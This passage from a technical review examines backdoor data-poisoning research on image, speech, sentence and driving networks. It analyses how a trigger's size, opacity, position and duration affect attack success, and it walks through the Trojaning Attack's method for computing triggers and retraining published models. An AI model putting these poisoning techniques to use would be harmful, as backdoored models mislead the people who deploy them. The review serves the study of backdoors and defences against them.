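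*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) also found that the type of pattern matters. It tested ResNet-50 and two versions of NasNet, a network designed by automated search, on CIFAR-10 and a set of flower photographs. The triggers included a black square and patterns laid over the whole image. According to Abad and colleagues, the square was the most effective. It was always 22 pixels in size and in the top left corner, so the experiment does not show how success changes with size or position.

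Truong and colleagues also tested four kinds of regularization, which changes training to discourage a network from fitting its examples too closely or in unwanted ways. Logit squeezing penalizes large output scores. Manifold Mixup trains the network on blends of the internal representations of two examples. Contrastive loss and soft-nearest-neighbours loss affect how closely the network groups examples of the same class.

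Regularization usually lowered attack success, which fits the results of *Backdoor Learning Curves* on constrained weights. But some forms had no effect and others slightly raised it, possibly because the poisoned images carry the target label. A method that pulls together examples with the same label also pulls the poisoned images towards the target class.

A few more rounds of training on a small set of clean images made the backdoors ineffective without harming the models' ordinary performance. Success rates measured right after poisoning may therefore overstate the risk to a user who continues training the model. Gu and colleagues' backdoor was more persistent when a user retrained only the last layers for Swedish signs, perhaps because the early layers that responded to the trigger did not change.

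### Does a larger trigger lower clean accuracy?

The theory predicts that a larger trigger will not lower clean accuracy if the poisoning rate stays the same. None of the image studies reports measurements that contradict this prediction, although the studies appear to disagree about it.

In the sweep by Abad and colleagues, the average drop in clean accuracy was below one percentage point for 11 of the 12 pairs of network and dataset. The exception was ResNet on TinyImageNet, which fell from 83.96% to 82.90% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and to 81.90% at 2%. Drops generally grew with the poisoning rate. VGG on MNIST was slightly more accurate with a backdoor than without one, but its accuracy varied too much between clean runs for the difference to mean much.

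Their accuracy table groups the results by poisoning rate and averages over the trigger's size, position and colour. It therefore does not isolate the effect of size, and a fall for large triggers could be offset by a rise for small ones. The spread within each average does limit how large such an effect could be. If three equal groups of runs have average accuracies that span R points, the standard deviation across all the runs must be at least R/√6. Assuming that the ± figures in the table are standard deviations across all the runs in each group, the average accuracies for the three trigger sizes can differ by at most:

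- between 0.5 and 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 2%, depending on the network
- about 2.4 points for ResNet on TinyImageNet at the same rate

A small effect of size in either direction is still possible.

*Explainability Matters* reports results for each trigger size separately. The study trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, to recognize 14 diseases in a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. The triggers were black squares from 1 × 1 to 4 × 4 pixels, added to 40% of the training images. Because an X-ray can show several diseases at once, the study measures performance with AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen case with a disease higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The results are pooled across all 14 diseases.

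The measure has three versions, which pair clean or triggered images with either the true labels or the attacker's labels. Only the version with clean images and true labels shows how well the backdoored network performs its normal task.

| Best value in any round of training | Clean model | 1 × 1 | 2 × 2 | 3 × 3 | 4 × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, clean images and true labels | 0.846 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.851 | 0.850 |
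| AUROC, triggered images and attacker's labels | 0.852 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AUROC, triggered images and true labels (highest value, worst for the attacker) | 0.848 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.704 | 0.727 |
| Attack success rate | 57.4% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |

Performance on clean images was slightly better with the two larger triggers than with the two smaller ones, as the theory predicts. This is weak support because the clean model's AUROC varied by 0.045 between four training runs, more than any difference between the trigger sizes.

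The success rates should also be read with caution. An attack counts as a success in this row if the network gives the target disease a probability of at least 0.6 in a patient who does not have it. The clean model already does this 57.4% of the time in its worst round of training. The table also reports the best round for the attacker, while a hospital would choose a version of the network without knowing about the trigger.

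The lowest success rate in any round rose sharply at 3 × 3 pixels, so the larger triggers were more dependable. The third row of the table shows the same thing. For the two smallest triggers, its highest value equals the best AUROC on clean images, as expected if the trigger had no effect at some point in training. A single pixel could trigger the backdoor, but whether it did seems to have depended on when training stopped.

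Li, Bai and colleagues (2022) make the opposite claim in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*. They use a backdoor to protect a dataset. The owner plants a trigger in the data and can later test whether someone's model responds to it, which would suggest that they trained the model on the dataset without permission. To make the backdoor less dangerous, the researchers design the trigger to cause unpredictable errors instead of one chosen answer. They count the trigger as successful when the model gets the triggered image wrong.

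The experiments tested six trigger sizes on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 10%. The sizes are probably side lengths in pixels, which would make the largest trigger about 14% of the image's area. One version of the method gives poisoned images random labels, and the other keeps the correct labels.

| Trigger size | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, clean accuracy | 90.6% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.5% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
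| Random labels, success rate | 82.6% | 83.5% | 86.3% | 86.4% | 86.1% | 88.3% |
| Correct labels, clean accuracy | 87.3% | 87.7% | 87.7% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 89.3% |
| Correct labels, success rate | 4.4% | 70.8% | 75.6% | 75.4% | 77.6% | 98.0% |

Attack success rose with trigger size in both versions, apart from small dips. Clean accuracy stayed level with random labels and rose by about two points with correct ones. Li, Bai and colleagues say that in ordinary targeted backdoors, by contrast, a larger patch lowers accuracy. They give no accuracy figures by size for those attacks, so this is a claim about other people's results.

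The accuracy figures from Li, Bai and colleagues are also not a clean test of the theory. In the version with correct labels, the training images contain faint changes instead of the patch. These changes are computed separately for each image and prepare the network to respond to the patch later. Li, Bai and colleagues think this is why accuracy did not fall as the patch grew. They also say this version's results vary considerably between training runs, and they report no error bars, so the two-point rise in accuracy may be chance.

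The attack tested on face, speech and driving models is a more direct comparison for a targeted backdoor with large patches. It used triggers covering 4%, 7% and 10% of the image's area.

### Triggers that change after training

In their sweep, Abad and colleagues kept the trigger in the same place in training and testing, but Li and colleagues found that moving a 3 × 3 patch slightly at test time more than halved the success rate. They trained VGG-19 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 25%, far above the rates in the sweep, so a lack of poisoned examples is unlikely to explain the drop.

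They also changed the patch's appearance without moving it. Its pixels were either black (0) or grey (128). Darkening the grey pixels at test time sharply reduced the attack's success, but brightening them did not. A backdoored network therefore responds to a stronger version of the trigger but can fail to respond to a weaker one, which agrees with Flynn and colleagues' account of mismatched triggers.

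Li and colleagues then altered the whole test image, as a user might before giving it to the model. They either flipped the image from left to right or shrank it by two or four pixels and added a black border at random to restore its original size. They tested three attacks: an opaque patch, a patch at 20% opacity, and a faint trigger on poisoned images that kept their correct labels. For each attack, they also trained a second network on poisoned images that they had randomly flipped and shrunk by up to four pixels. The table gives the success rates for VGG-19.

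| Attack | Unaltered | Flipped | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque patch | 100% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| Opaque patch, altered in training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Patch at 20% opacity | 100% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
| Patch at 20% opacity, altered in training | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Correct labels | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| Correct labels, altered in training | 86.0% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 90.9% |

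Without the altered training images, flipping images or shrinking them by four pixels nearly eliminated the first two backdoors. Flipping did not affect the third because its trigger is symmetrical. Training with altered triggers restored the success rate to at least 98.7% for both patches. For the attack with correct labels, it recovered most of the lost success but lowered success on unaltered images from 95.6% to 86.0%. Li and colleagues point out that this attack poisons fewer images, which gives the network fewer chances to learn each variation.

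Shrinking changes both the trigger's size and its position, but the change in size is small. Shrinking an image from 32 to 28 pixels reduces a 3-pixel patch to about 2.6 pixels wide. The border can also move the patch by up to four pixels horizontally and vertically. If the software chooses each position equally often, the patch stays in its original corner in one case in 25. When the image shrinks by two pixels, the patch stays there in one case in nine, and more of the attacks succeed. Position is therefore probably the main cause of the failures, although the experiment does not separate it from size.

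If only the poisoned training images had the black border, the border itself might act as the trigger. To rule this out, Li and colleagues also altered the clean training images when they measured these success rates.

Photographs change a trigger in similar ways, since its size and position in the image depend on where the camera is. Li and colleagues printed CIFAR-10 images with the opaque patch on them and photographed the prints from near and far. They also photographed pictures unlike anything in the training data, with the trigger on them. The network trained with altered triggers labelled every example as the target, "deer", while the network trained with a fixed trigger gave the ordinary labels. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, present the test with near and far prints as evidence that flipping and shrinking can stand in for the changes a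 camera makes. They show only a few photographs and give no success rate, so the test doesn't establish how far away the camera can be, or how small the trigger can become, before the attack fails.

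## One attack tested on face, speech and driving models

The largest square that Abad and colleagues tested covered 0.64% of the image. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2018, Liu, Ma and colleagues tested triggers that cover 4%, 7% and 10%. Their method also works on sound and text, and theirs was an early attempt, possibly the first, to try one backdoor method in several domains.

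The researchers tested the attack on five networks that other people had already trained. One recognizes faces, one recognizes spoken digits, one estimates a person's age from a photograph, one judges whether a sentence is positive or negative, and one steers a car in a simulator.

The attacker retrains a published network on substitute data, without its original training data. This retraining can damage the network's ordinary performance whatever the trigger looks like, so a drop in that performance is not necessarily due to the trigger.

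### How the attack works

The attacker first chooses which part of the input the trigger will occupy, such as a small square in a photograph or a short stretch of a recording. This sets the trigger's size, shape and placement but not its content.

Next, the attacker picks a neuron in one of the network's middle layers. Some neurons barely respond to the chosen region, so Liu and colleagues pick the neuron with the strongest connections to the layer before it. This is the neuron t with the largest Σⱼ |W(j, t)|, where W(j, t) is the weight from neuron j in the previous layer to neuron t.

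The attacker then computes the trigger with gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, but changes the input and keeps the weights fixed. The input starts with random values in the chosen region and zeros elsewhere. Each step changes the region's values to reduce (v − f(x))², where x is the input, f(x) is the neuron's output and v is the high output that the attacker wants. In the face network, this raised one neuron's output from 0 to 107.

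The attacker also needs a substitute for the missing training data. For each person the face network can recognise, the attacker takes an average of many faces from a public collection and adjusts its pixels until the network classifies it as that person with high confidence. The resulting image usually looks nothing like the person. It also has sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which the network might learn as facial features, so Liu and colleagues smooth it. In their example, smoothing raised clean accuracy from 69.7% to 71.4%.

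Finally, the attacker retrains the layers after the chosen neuron on pairs of reconstructed images. One image in each pair has no trigger and keeps its label, while the other has the trigger and the target label. Retraining strengthens the path from the chosen neuron to the target and weakens other paths to it, which keeps the model from misclassifying ordinary faces as the target.

Half of the retraining examples therefore carry the trigger, compared with at most 2% in the sweep by Abad and colleagues. With so many poisoned examples, these experiments can't show whether a larger trigger makes up for a low poisoning rate.

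Liu and colleagues ran everything on a laptop. The speech attack took about seven hours and the driving attack less than two. Reconstructing data for the face network took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days, although they say that the attack can handle a very complex network within a single day.

### Computed and arbitrary triggers

Liu and colleagues argue that an arbitrary trigger, such as a company logo, affects many neurons slightly and none strongly. Retraining has to enlarge many weights to turn those small effects into a chosen answer, and this disturbs the network's ordinary answers. In one trial, they looked for the neurons that responded to an arbitrary trigger and increased the weights from those neurons to the output. Clean accuracy was 65% and the attack success rate was 64%. This trial seems to have skipped the retraining on reconstructed images, so the trigger may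 not be the only reason for the poor result.

In the face network, the attack worked better with a well-connected neuron than with one picked at random. For the random neuron, the calculation failed and the neuron's output stayed at 0, so the trigger was in effect an arbitrary pattern. The network then had a clean accuracy of 57.3% and an attack success rate of 47.4%, compared with 71.7% and 91.6% for the well-connected neuron.

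An attacker could also skip the inner neuron and compute a trigger that directly excites the output for the target person. This succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 100% for an inner neuron. Clean accuracy was 78.0% in both cases. Liu and colleagues say the success rate was lower because the trigger region may have little influence on that output in the original network, and because no layers remain after the output for the attacker to retrain. The calculation raised the output to 0.987, close to its maximum of 1, but with the rest of the image blank. On a real photograph, facial features that indicate someone else probably outweigh the trigger.

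The reconstructed images also affect how well the attack works. When Liu and colleagues retrained the face network only on public photographs with the trigger added, it identified 99% of triggered faces from that public collection as the target, but only 36% of triggered faces of people it was originally trained to recognize. Retraining had changed the weights too little to override what the network had learned about those people.

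Arbitrary triggers do better when the attacker has real training data, as the single-pixel backdoor of Gu and colleagues suggests. *TROJANZOO*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences for image classifiers by Pang, Zhang and colleagues, compared the *BadNets* method, which uses an arbitrary trigger, with that of Liu and colleagues, which computes one. On CIFAR-10, computing the trigger helped mainly when the trigger was faint. With an opaque trigger of one pixel, the success rates were 95.1% for the arbitrary trigger and 98.1% for the computed one. With a 3 × 3 patch at 80% transparency, they were 72.4% and 91.5%.

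### Results for three trigger sizes

Liu and colleagues tested three trigger sizes on the face network and three on the speech network. Without a backdoor, the face network's accuracy was 78.0% and the speech network's was about 99%. The table gives success rates for two kinds of input. "Original data" come from the dataset that accompanied each network, and "outside data" come from another collection. For the face network, the outside data contain only strangers.

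| Trigger size | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy drop (points) | Success, original data | Success, outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, 4% of the image | 55.2% | 22.8 | 71.5% | 100% |
| Face, 7% | 72.0% | 6.1 | 98.8% | 100% |
| Face, 10% | 78.0% | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Speech, 5% of the length | 92.0% | 7.0 | 82.8% | 99.8% |
| Speech, 10% | 96.8% | 2.3 | 96.3% | 100% |
| Speech, 15% | 97.5% | 1.5 | 100% | 100% |

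Success on original data rises with trigger size and approaches 100%, as the theory predicts. On outside data it is at least 99.8% at every size, so a test that used only strangers' faces would have suggested that size makes no difference. A trigger has little to override in a stranger's face because the network has no confident answer for it. In one demonstration, the clean face network identified two strangers as people it was trained to recognize, with confidences of only 0.33 and 0.05.

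Liu and colleagues attribute the rise in both accuracy and attack success to larger triggers making triggered inputs easier to distinguish from ordinary ones. A similar explanation applies to the toy case. Enlarging the trigger from 4% to 10% of the image gives it 2.5 times as many pixels, which would cut the disturbance to clean scores by 37% if those pixels varied independently. Liu and colleagues also found that most of the lost accuracy came from borderline cases, where even a modest disturbance can change the model's output.

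Trigger size had weaker effects on two other networks. A technical report by Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017), also titled *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, includes results for the age network, which sorts faces into eight age ranges. With triggers of 4%, 7% and 10%, clean accuracy was 54.0%, 54.5% and 55.7%, compared with 55.8% for the clean network. The attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time at every size, so a larger trigger could hardly raise the success rate. Liu and colleagues suggest that age recognition relies on fewer features than face recognition does.

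In the sentence network, the trigger is a sequence of words starting at the 25th word of a 64-word input. Triggers of one, three and five words had success rates of 75.3%, 76.6% and 90.8%, while clean accuracy was 75.0%, 75.8% and 75.5%. The five-word trigger fills 7.8% of the input. The network has only two possible answers, and the success rate seems to include sentences that were already positive. If half the sentences were positive, a trigger with no effect would score about 50%. The three triggers also contain different words, so they differ in more than length.

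### How reliable are the size results?

Clean accuracy rises at every step in both the face and speech sweeps. Three unrelated numbers are in increasing order one time in six, so both sweeps would show this pattern by chance one time in 36. The order alone is modest evidence of a real trend, and the strength of the evidence also depends heavily on whether the differences are larger than the variation between training runs.

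Liu and colleagues give no error bars, but some settings appear twice in the paper with different results. The success rate of the 10% speech trigger is 100% in the overview table and 96.3% in the detailed table. A 7% face trigger at 30% transparency succeeded 86.8% of the time in one table and 83.7% in another. Differences of three or four points in success rate, such as the one between the last two trigger sizes in the speech sweep, may therefore not reflect a real effect. The other changes in success on original data between trigger sizes are larger, except the last one for faces.

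The team also produced a separate set of results for the same three sizes of opaque face trigger. Clean accuracy was 61.4%, 71.4% and 78.2%, and success was 66.5%, 98.5% and 100%. Accuracy for the smallest trigger is six points higher than in the table above, but the order is the same and the differences between sizes are still large, so trigger size probably does have an effect for this network and method.

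It is less certain that small triggers would also reduce accuracy with another method, because the attacker here retrained on reconstructed images. Liu and colleagues also tried adding the original dataset to the retraining. The face network's clean accuracy was then 79.6%, slightly above that of the clean network, but the attack succeeded only 67.2% of the time. The speech network had a clean accuracy of 99.0% and an attack success rate of 96.8%. They warn that these networks may only be better at the examples they were retrained on. Even so, the results suggest that an attacker with the real data might lose much less accuracy with a small trigger. Abad and colleagues, who had real data, usually saw accuracy drop by less than one percentage point with far smaller patches.

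A 23-point rise in clean accuracy is consistent with the prediction that trigger size is harmless, but the theory does not easily explain a rise that large. The trigger's content also changes with its size, because the calculation fits it to the chosen region. A 10% trigger may therefore excite the neuron more strongly than a 4% one, as well as cover more of the face.

The speech trigger raises a separate problem, because even a clean network could mistake it for the target word. Liu and colleagues describe the trigger in their conference slides as an "sss" at the beginning of the recording, and in their example it turns "seven" into "zero". In the paper's example, it turns "five" into "seven". Both target words start with an s or z sound, so a longer "sss" might succeed partly because of this resemblance. Liu and colleagues do not report how the clean speech network responds to the trigger,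 so the size of this effect is unknown.

The researchers also added the trigger in software. They converted each spectrogram to audio, inserted the sound and converted the result back, which adds some random noise. Later speech studies test more trigger durations, and one group reused this digit task to test a defence.

### Transparency

Liu and colleagues also blended a 7% trigger into the face images at four levels of transparency. The attack's success rate on original data was 98.8% with an opaque trigger, 86.8% at 30% transparency, 59.2% at 50% and 36.2% at 70%. Clean accuracy stayed between 71.7% and 72.0%.

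These figures conflict with the overview table, which lists a face trigger of 7% at 70% transparency with a success rate of 95.5%. The table's figures match those for a trigger shaped like the Apple logo. The "70%" may be opacity, which would make the transparency 30%.

The team also retrained the face network for every combination of three trigger sizes and four transparencies. The table gives success rates on original data, with clean accuracy in the last row.

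| Transparency | 4% of the image | 7% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 30% | 54.3% | 79.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 46.2% | 53.1% | 90.5% |
| 70% | 40.6% | 34.9% | 37.5% |
| Clean accuracy, all transparencies | 61.4–61.8% | 71.3–71.5% | 78.1–78.2% |

Larger triggers made the attack much more successful at up to 50% transparency, but size made no difference at 70%, when the triggers were very faint.

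Clean accuracy depends on the trigger's size but not on its transparency. If larger triggers preserved accuracy by making triggered images easier to distinguish from clean ones, more transparent triggers should have lowered it, because they make the images harder to distinguish. Something else about the larger region must preserve clean accuracy, and the experiments don't identify it.

By the theory's measure of overall strength, a√k, an opaque 4% trigger is slightly stronger than a 7% trigger at 30% transparency, but it succeeded less often. Area multiplied by opacity fits the table better. This product is 4 for the opaque 4% trigger (67% success), 4.9 for the 7% trigger at 30% transparency (80%) and 5 for the 10% trigger at 50% transparency (91%). When the product is 7 or more, the success rate is at least 98%.

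A plausible reason is that the layers before the chosen neuron keep their original weights, and the calculation adjusts every pixel of the trigger to increase that neuron's activation. The pixels' effects then add up, so doubling the area does about as much as doubling the opacity. An arbitrary patch would lack this advantage because some of its pixels would counteract others.

The faintest 4% triggers succeeded more often than the product would suggest, but some of those successes may be ordinary mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that a backdoored face network's wrong answers cluster on the target, while a clean network's errors are spread almost evenly. The networks with 4% triggers had an error rate on clean faces about 16 percentage points higher than the clean network's. If the networks mistook most of those faces for the target, such mistakes would count as successes even when the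 trigger did nothing.

Pang and colleagues likewise found that transparency mattered more than size. They tested patches from 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels on CIFAR-10, covering about 0.4% to 2.4% of the image. At 80% transparency, going from the smallest patch to the largest raised the success rate by less than 10 percentage points for most of the eight attacks, including that of Liu and colleagues. With a 3 × 3 patch, the success rate of most attacks fell sharply once transparency passed 60%. Pang and colleagues kept the drop in accuracy on clean images below three percentage points in these tests, so they could not have seen the large losses of accuracy that Liu and colleagues found with small triggers.

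### Shape and the number of neurons

Liu and colleagues also compared three trigger shapes on the face network. A square succeeded 86.8% of the time, the Apple logo 95.5% and a watermark spread across the whole image only 59.1%. Clean accuracy was 71.7%, 75.4% and 74.8%, respectively. The square's figures match those of a 7% trigger at 30% transparency, so the comparison probably used that setting.

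The paper attributes the watermark's low success to pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small area of the image. A compact trigger can produce the largest value across a group of neighbouring areas. The thin lines of a watermark compete with facial features everywhere, so pooling discards many of their signals.

This explanation may be right for the face network, but it does not hold for every network. In Liu and colleagues' 2017 technical report, the watermark succeeded 98.8% of the time on the age network, but clean accuracy fell to 44.7%, compared with 55.6% for the square. Pang and colleagues took a 3 × 3 patch and scattered its nine pixels at random over small images. This raised the success rate of Liu and colleagues' method from 91.5% to 98.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest that the attack has more possible triggers to choose from when the trigger doesn't have to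 be a square. Scattering a trigger can therefore help or hurt, depending on the network and on how thinly the trigger is spread.

The choice of neurons also matters. When Liu and colleagues used all the neurons in a layer of the face network instead of one, clean accuracy fell from 71.7% to 62.2% and attack success fell from 86.8% to 53.4%. Some neurons in that layer are hard to excite from the trigger region. In the smaller speech network, most neurons were easy to excite, and using all of them changed clean accuracy by only 0.2 points and left attack success at 100%.

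The attack usually worked best when the chosen neuron was in a middle layer of the network. Neurons near the input respond to only a small part of the image, so much of the trigger has no effect on them. Choosing a neuron near the output leaves few layers to retrain. The trigger size an attack needs may therefore depend on which layer the attacker chooses.

### When the user changes the network or the image

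Someone who downloads a backdoored network may adapt it to a new task. Liu and colleagues took the age network, whose trigger covered 7% of the image at 30% transparency, and retrained its last two layers to recognize gender. The new network's accuracy was 76.2% on clean faces and 56.0% on triggered ones. A network without the backdoor scored 76.7% and 74.8%, so covering part of the face explains little of the drop. The new task has no target label, so the backdoor only causes errors, much as it did in Gu and colleagues' test with Swedish signs.

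Retraining more of the network weakens the backdoor more. Pang and colleagues found that this attack succeeded 89.6% of the time when the user retrained only the part added for the new task, and 27.1% of the time when the user retrained the whole network.

A user might also alter each image before classifying it. Liu and colleagues reduced the number of colours until each channel had only two levels. The face network's clean accuracy fell from 71.8% to 30.4%, while attack success rose from 83.7% to 96.7%. The change may have raised the trigger's contrast while removing the shading that distinguishes faces.

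Blurring worked better against the trigger. Replacing each pixel with the median of an 8 × 8 block cut the attack's success rate from 86.2% to 52.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 69.0% to 59.9%. So a patch can keep its full area and still lose much of its effect if it relies on fine detail. To discourage users from blurring, the attacker had retrained the network to misclassify blurred faces.

### A billboard in a driving simulator

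The driving network steers a car in a simulator made by Udacity, an online education company. It has seven layers and converts an image of the road into a steering value between −1 and 1. The trigger is a roadside billboard with a special image on it. Liu and colleagues placed it at several points along the road and retrained the network to steer slightly to the right whenever the billboard was in view.

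Error was the sum of (predicted steering − correct steering)². Without the billboard, it was 0.018 for both the clean and backdoored networks. With the billboard in sight, the backdoored network's error was 0.393, about 22 times as large. Snapshots from one run show the car turning right near the billboard and leaving the track.

These errors are hard to convert into an amount of steering because a sum grows with the number of images, which the paper does not give. If the figures are averages instead, the typical error was √0.018 = 0.13 without the billboard and √0.393 = 0.63 with it. On a scale that ends at 1, an error of 0.63 is more than a slight turn, although squaring gives extra weight to a few large mistakes. Squaring also removes the direction of the error, so only the snapshots show that the car turned the way the attacker wanted.

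Driving differs from classifying separate photographs because each steering decision affects the next image. A small turn to the right gives the network a view from closer to the edge of the road, which may be unlike anything in its training data. The network could then steer badly even after the billboard is out of sight. If Liu and colleagues measured the error while the car was driving, part of it may come from these unfamiliar views.

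The test also lacks a control. Liu and colleagues do not report how the clean network drives past the same billboard, and a small network trained on one simulated environment might react to any large new object. They tested in only one environment because creating another was difficult. The result shows that a backdoor can work through a continuous steering output, but not how often it would work on other roads.

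Liu and colleagues did not vary the billboard's size. Its apparent size changed as the car approached, but they give no results by distance. Their results therefore don't show how near the car had to be before the network responded, or whether a smaller billboard would have worked. The simulator draws the billboard as part of the scene, so its position and perspective change from one image to the next. Liu and colleagues exposed the network to some of this variation by retraining it with the billboard in several places, much as Li and colleagues did by flipping and shrinking their poisoned images.

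## Sounds added to speech: duration, position and loudness

Researchers can separately vary a sound trigger's length, position (when it starts) and loudness. Liu and colleagues varied only the length in their speech experiments. Koffas and colleagues varied the length and position but not the loudness. Other experiments have tested loudness with rain, clicks and sirens.

### A tone too high to hear

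Koffas and colleagues used a pure tone at 21 kHz as the trigger, just above the limit of human hearing at about 20 kHz. Because people can't hear it, a long tone is no more noticeable than a short one. The researchers added the tone to one-second recordings of spoken commands, using one set with 10 different words and another with 30. They tested four short tones (20, 40, 60 and 80 milliseconds) and four long ones (250, 500, 750 and 1,000 milliseconds). They placed each tone at the beginning, middle or end of the recording, or split it into five equal pieces and spread them out.

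The researchers attacked three networks. Two were convolutional, with about 285,000 and about 6 million weights. The third was an LSTM, which processes the windows of a recording in order, with an attention layer that makes some moments count more than others.

Even with a hard case, a 20-millisecond tone in the middle of the recording, the attack succeeded close to 100% of the time on both convolutional networks once 200 training recordings contained the tone. To keep differences between triggers visible, Koffas and colleagues then poisoned only 20 to 80 recordings for these networks and 40 to 160 for the LSTM. Eighty recordings are 0.59% of the ten-word training set and 0.21% of the thirty-word set. The success rates include test recordings of the target word, so a trigger with no effect would still have a success rate of about 10% with ten words and 3% with thirty.

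The attack's success rate rose roughly linearly with the tone's duration, except where it was already high. Long tones worked well even with 20 poisoned recordings. Short tones had low success rates with 20 and much higher rates with 80. Both results fit the theory's predictions about trigger size and poisoning rate. The LSTM was harder to attack than the convolutional networks, even with twice as many poisoned recordings.

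Position mattered only for short tones, partly because the longest tones cover much of the same audio wherever they are placed. A one-second tone fills the whole recording, and 750-millisecond tones at the beginning and end overlap by 500 milliseconds. Among the short tones, the best position depended on the network, as in the image sweep by Abad and colleagues. The middle was worst for the small convolutional network, the end was best for the LSTM, and the beginning was slightly better for the large convolutional network.

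Splitting the tone into five pieces made the attack clearly more successful against the small convolutional network and the LSTM. Against the large convolutional network, splitting helped only when the tone lasted 20 milliseconds in total.

### Counting the windows a tone touches

Koffas and colleagues attribute the effect of duration to the number of MFCC windows that contain part of the tone. Each window lasts 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, so a continuous tone of d milliseconds overlaps about (d + 25)/10 windows. The same tone split into five equal pieces overlaps about (d + 125)/10. The split therefore adds about ten windows whatever the tone's length, as long as the gaps between the pieces are longer than a window.

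| Total duration of the tone | Windows touched, one piece | Windows touched, five pieces | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 4.5 | 14.5 | 3.2 |
| 40 ms | 6.5 | 16.5 | 2.5 |
| 80 ms | 10.5 | 20.5 | 2.0 |
| 250 ms | 27.5 | 37.5 | 1.4 |
| 500 ms | 52.5 | 62.5 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 ms | 98 | 98 | 1.0 |

The counts, which are averages for tones away from the ends of the recording, agree with the main results. The number of windows rises linearly with duration, as success did, and splitting makes the most difference to the shortest tones. A 20-millisecond tone split into five pieces has the same window count as a continuous 120-millisecond tone.

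A window with a 4-millisecond piece of the tone has a fifth of the energy of one with 20 milliseconds. MFCCs use the logarithm of the energy, so the difference is 7 decibels. That is small compared with the jump from near silence to a tone, so using short pieces only slightly weakens the attack. Spreading the trigger out therefore helped in speech, whereas the watermark that Liu and colleagues spread across face images did worse than a compact square, probably because pooling discarded much of it.

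Koffas and colleagues suggest that a tone works better when it does not overlap with the spoken word, which could explain why the middle was the worst position for the small network. The tone and the word have different frequencies, but each MFCC combines energy from all the frequency bands, so both affect the same coefficients. In the middle of the recording, these coefficients vary a great deal from word to word, which makes the tone harder to distinguish. They vary less near the ends, where there is usually less speech. The number of windows does not explain the result, because a tone at the very beginning or end touches no more windows than one in the middle, and may touch fewer.

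The tone was also an unusually easy trigger to learn. The original recordings have 16,000 measurements per second, which can represent frequencies only up to 8 kHz. Koffas and colleagues converted them to 44,100 measurements per second to add the tone, but this could not restore the higher frequencies missing from the originals. Every clean recording was therefore almost silent around 21 kHz, like the dark corner in the digit images of Gu and colleagues. Recordings made at the higher rate would contain some noise around that frequency, and a short tone might stand out less.

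When Koffas and colleagues played poisoned recordings very loudly, they could hear a faint click where the tone began, so some of the trigger's energy must be in the audible range. A trigger split into five pieces starts five times, which may also have contributed to its success.

### Did longer tones reduce clean accuracy?

Koffas and colleagues report clean accuracy for each number of poisoned recordings, averaged over all trigger durations and positions. The table gives percentages, with the numbers of poisoned recordings for the LSTM in brackets.

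| Network, number of words | Clean model | 20 poisoned (40) | 40 poisoned (80) | 60 poisoned (120) | 80 poisoned (160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, 10 | 90.13 ± 0.53 | 90.22 ± 0.13 | 90.19 ± 0.09 | 90.16 ± 0.11 | 90.14 ± 0.09 |
| Small convolutional, 30 | 87.58 ± 0.45 | 87.52 ± 0.11 | 87.46 ± 0.16 | 87.49 ± 0.08 | 87.47 ± 0.12 |
| Large convolutional, 10 | 95.71 ± 0.42 | 95.82 ± 0.12 | 95.82 ± 0.14 | 95.85 ± 0.13 | 95.85 ± 0.11 |
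| Large convolutional, 30 | 95.14 ± 0.54 | 94.82 ± 1.53 | 94.61 ± 2.61 | 94.24 ± 2.29 | 93.52 ± 3.62 |
| LSTM, 10 | 91.27 ± 1.22 | 91.09 ± 0.35 | 91.13 ± 0.29 | 90.97 ± 0.46 | 90.72 ± 0.36 |
| LSTM, 30 | 91.45 ± 0.75 | 91.76 ± 0.20 | 91.63 ± 0.21 | 91.59 ± 0.24 | 91.77 ± 0.24 |

The grouped results don't show the effect of duration directly, but the spreads give some indirect evidence. For the backdoored models, the ± figures appear to be the variation between triggers after each trigger's 15 training runs are averaged. An average of 15 runs varies about a quarter as much as a single run (1/√15). For the small convolutional network with ten words, chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.53/√15 = 0.14 points. The reported spreads, between 0.09 and 0.13 points, are slightly smaller than that.

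The same calculation gives roughly the observed spread in every row except the one for the large convolutional network with 30 words. So in the other five rows, clean accuracy seems to have been about the same with long and short tones, as the theory predicts for a fixed poisoning rate.

The large network's accuracy with 30 words fell by up to 1.6 points, and the spread was far larger than chance would produce. A few failed training runs could explain this. A network that guesses among 30 words is right about 3% of the time, so one such run in 15 would lower the average for its trigger by about six points. Particular triggers could also have caused the fall, and it is impossible to tell from the grouped averages which explanation is right.

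### The tone in a room

Koffas and colleagues also played the tone from either a laptop or home cinema speakers to an Android phone running the small convolutional network. They used 80 poisoned recordings and a one-second tone, which they expected to make the attack strongest. They tested the phone right next to the source and 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres away, 15 times each, both in silence and while someone said the nine words other than the target.

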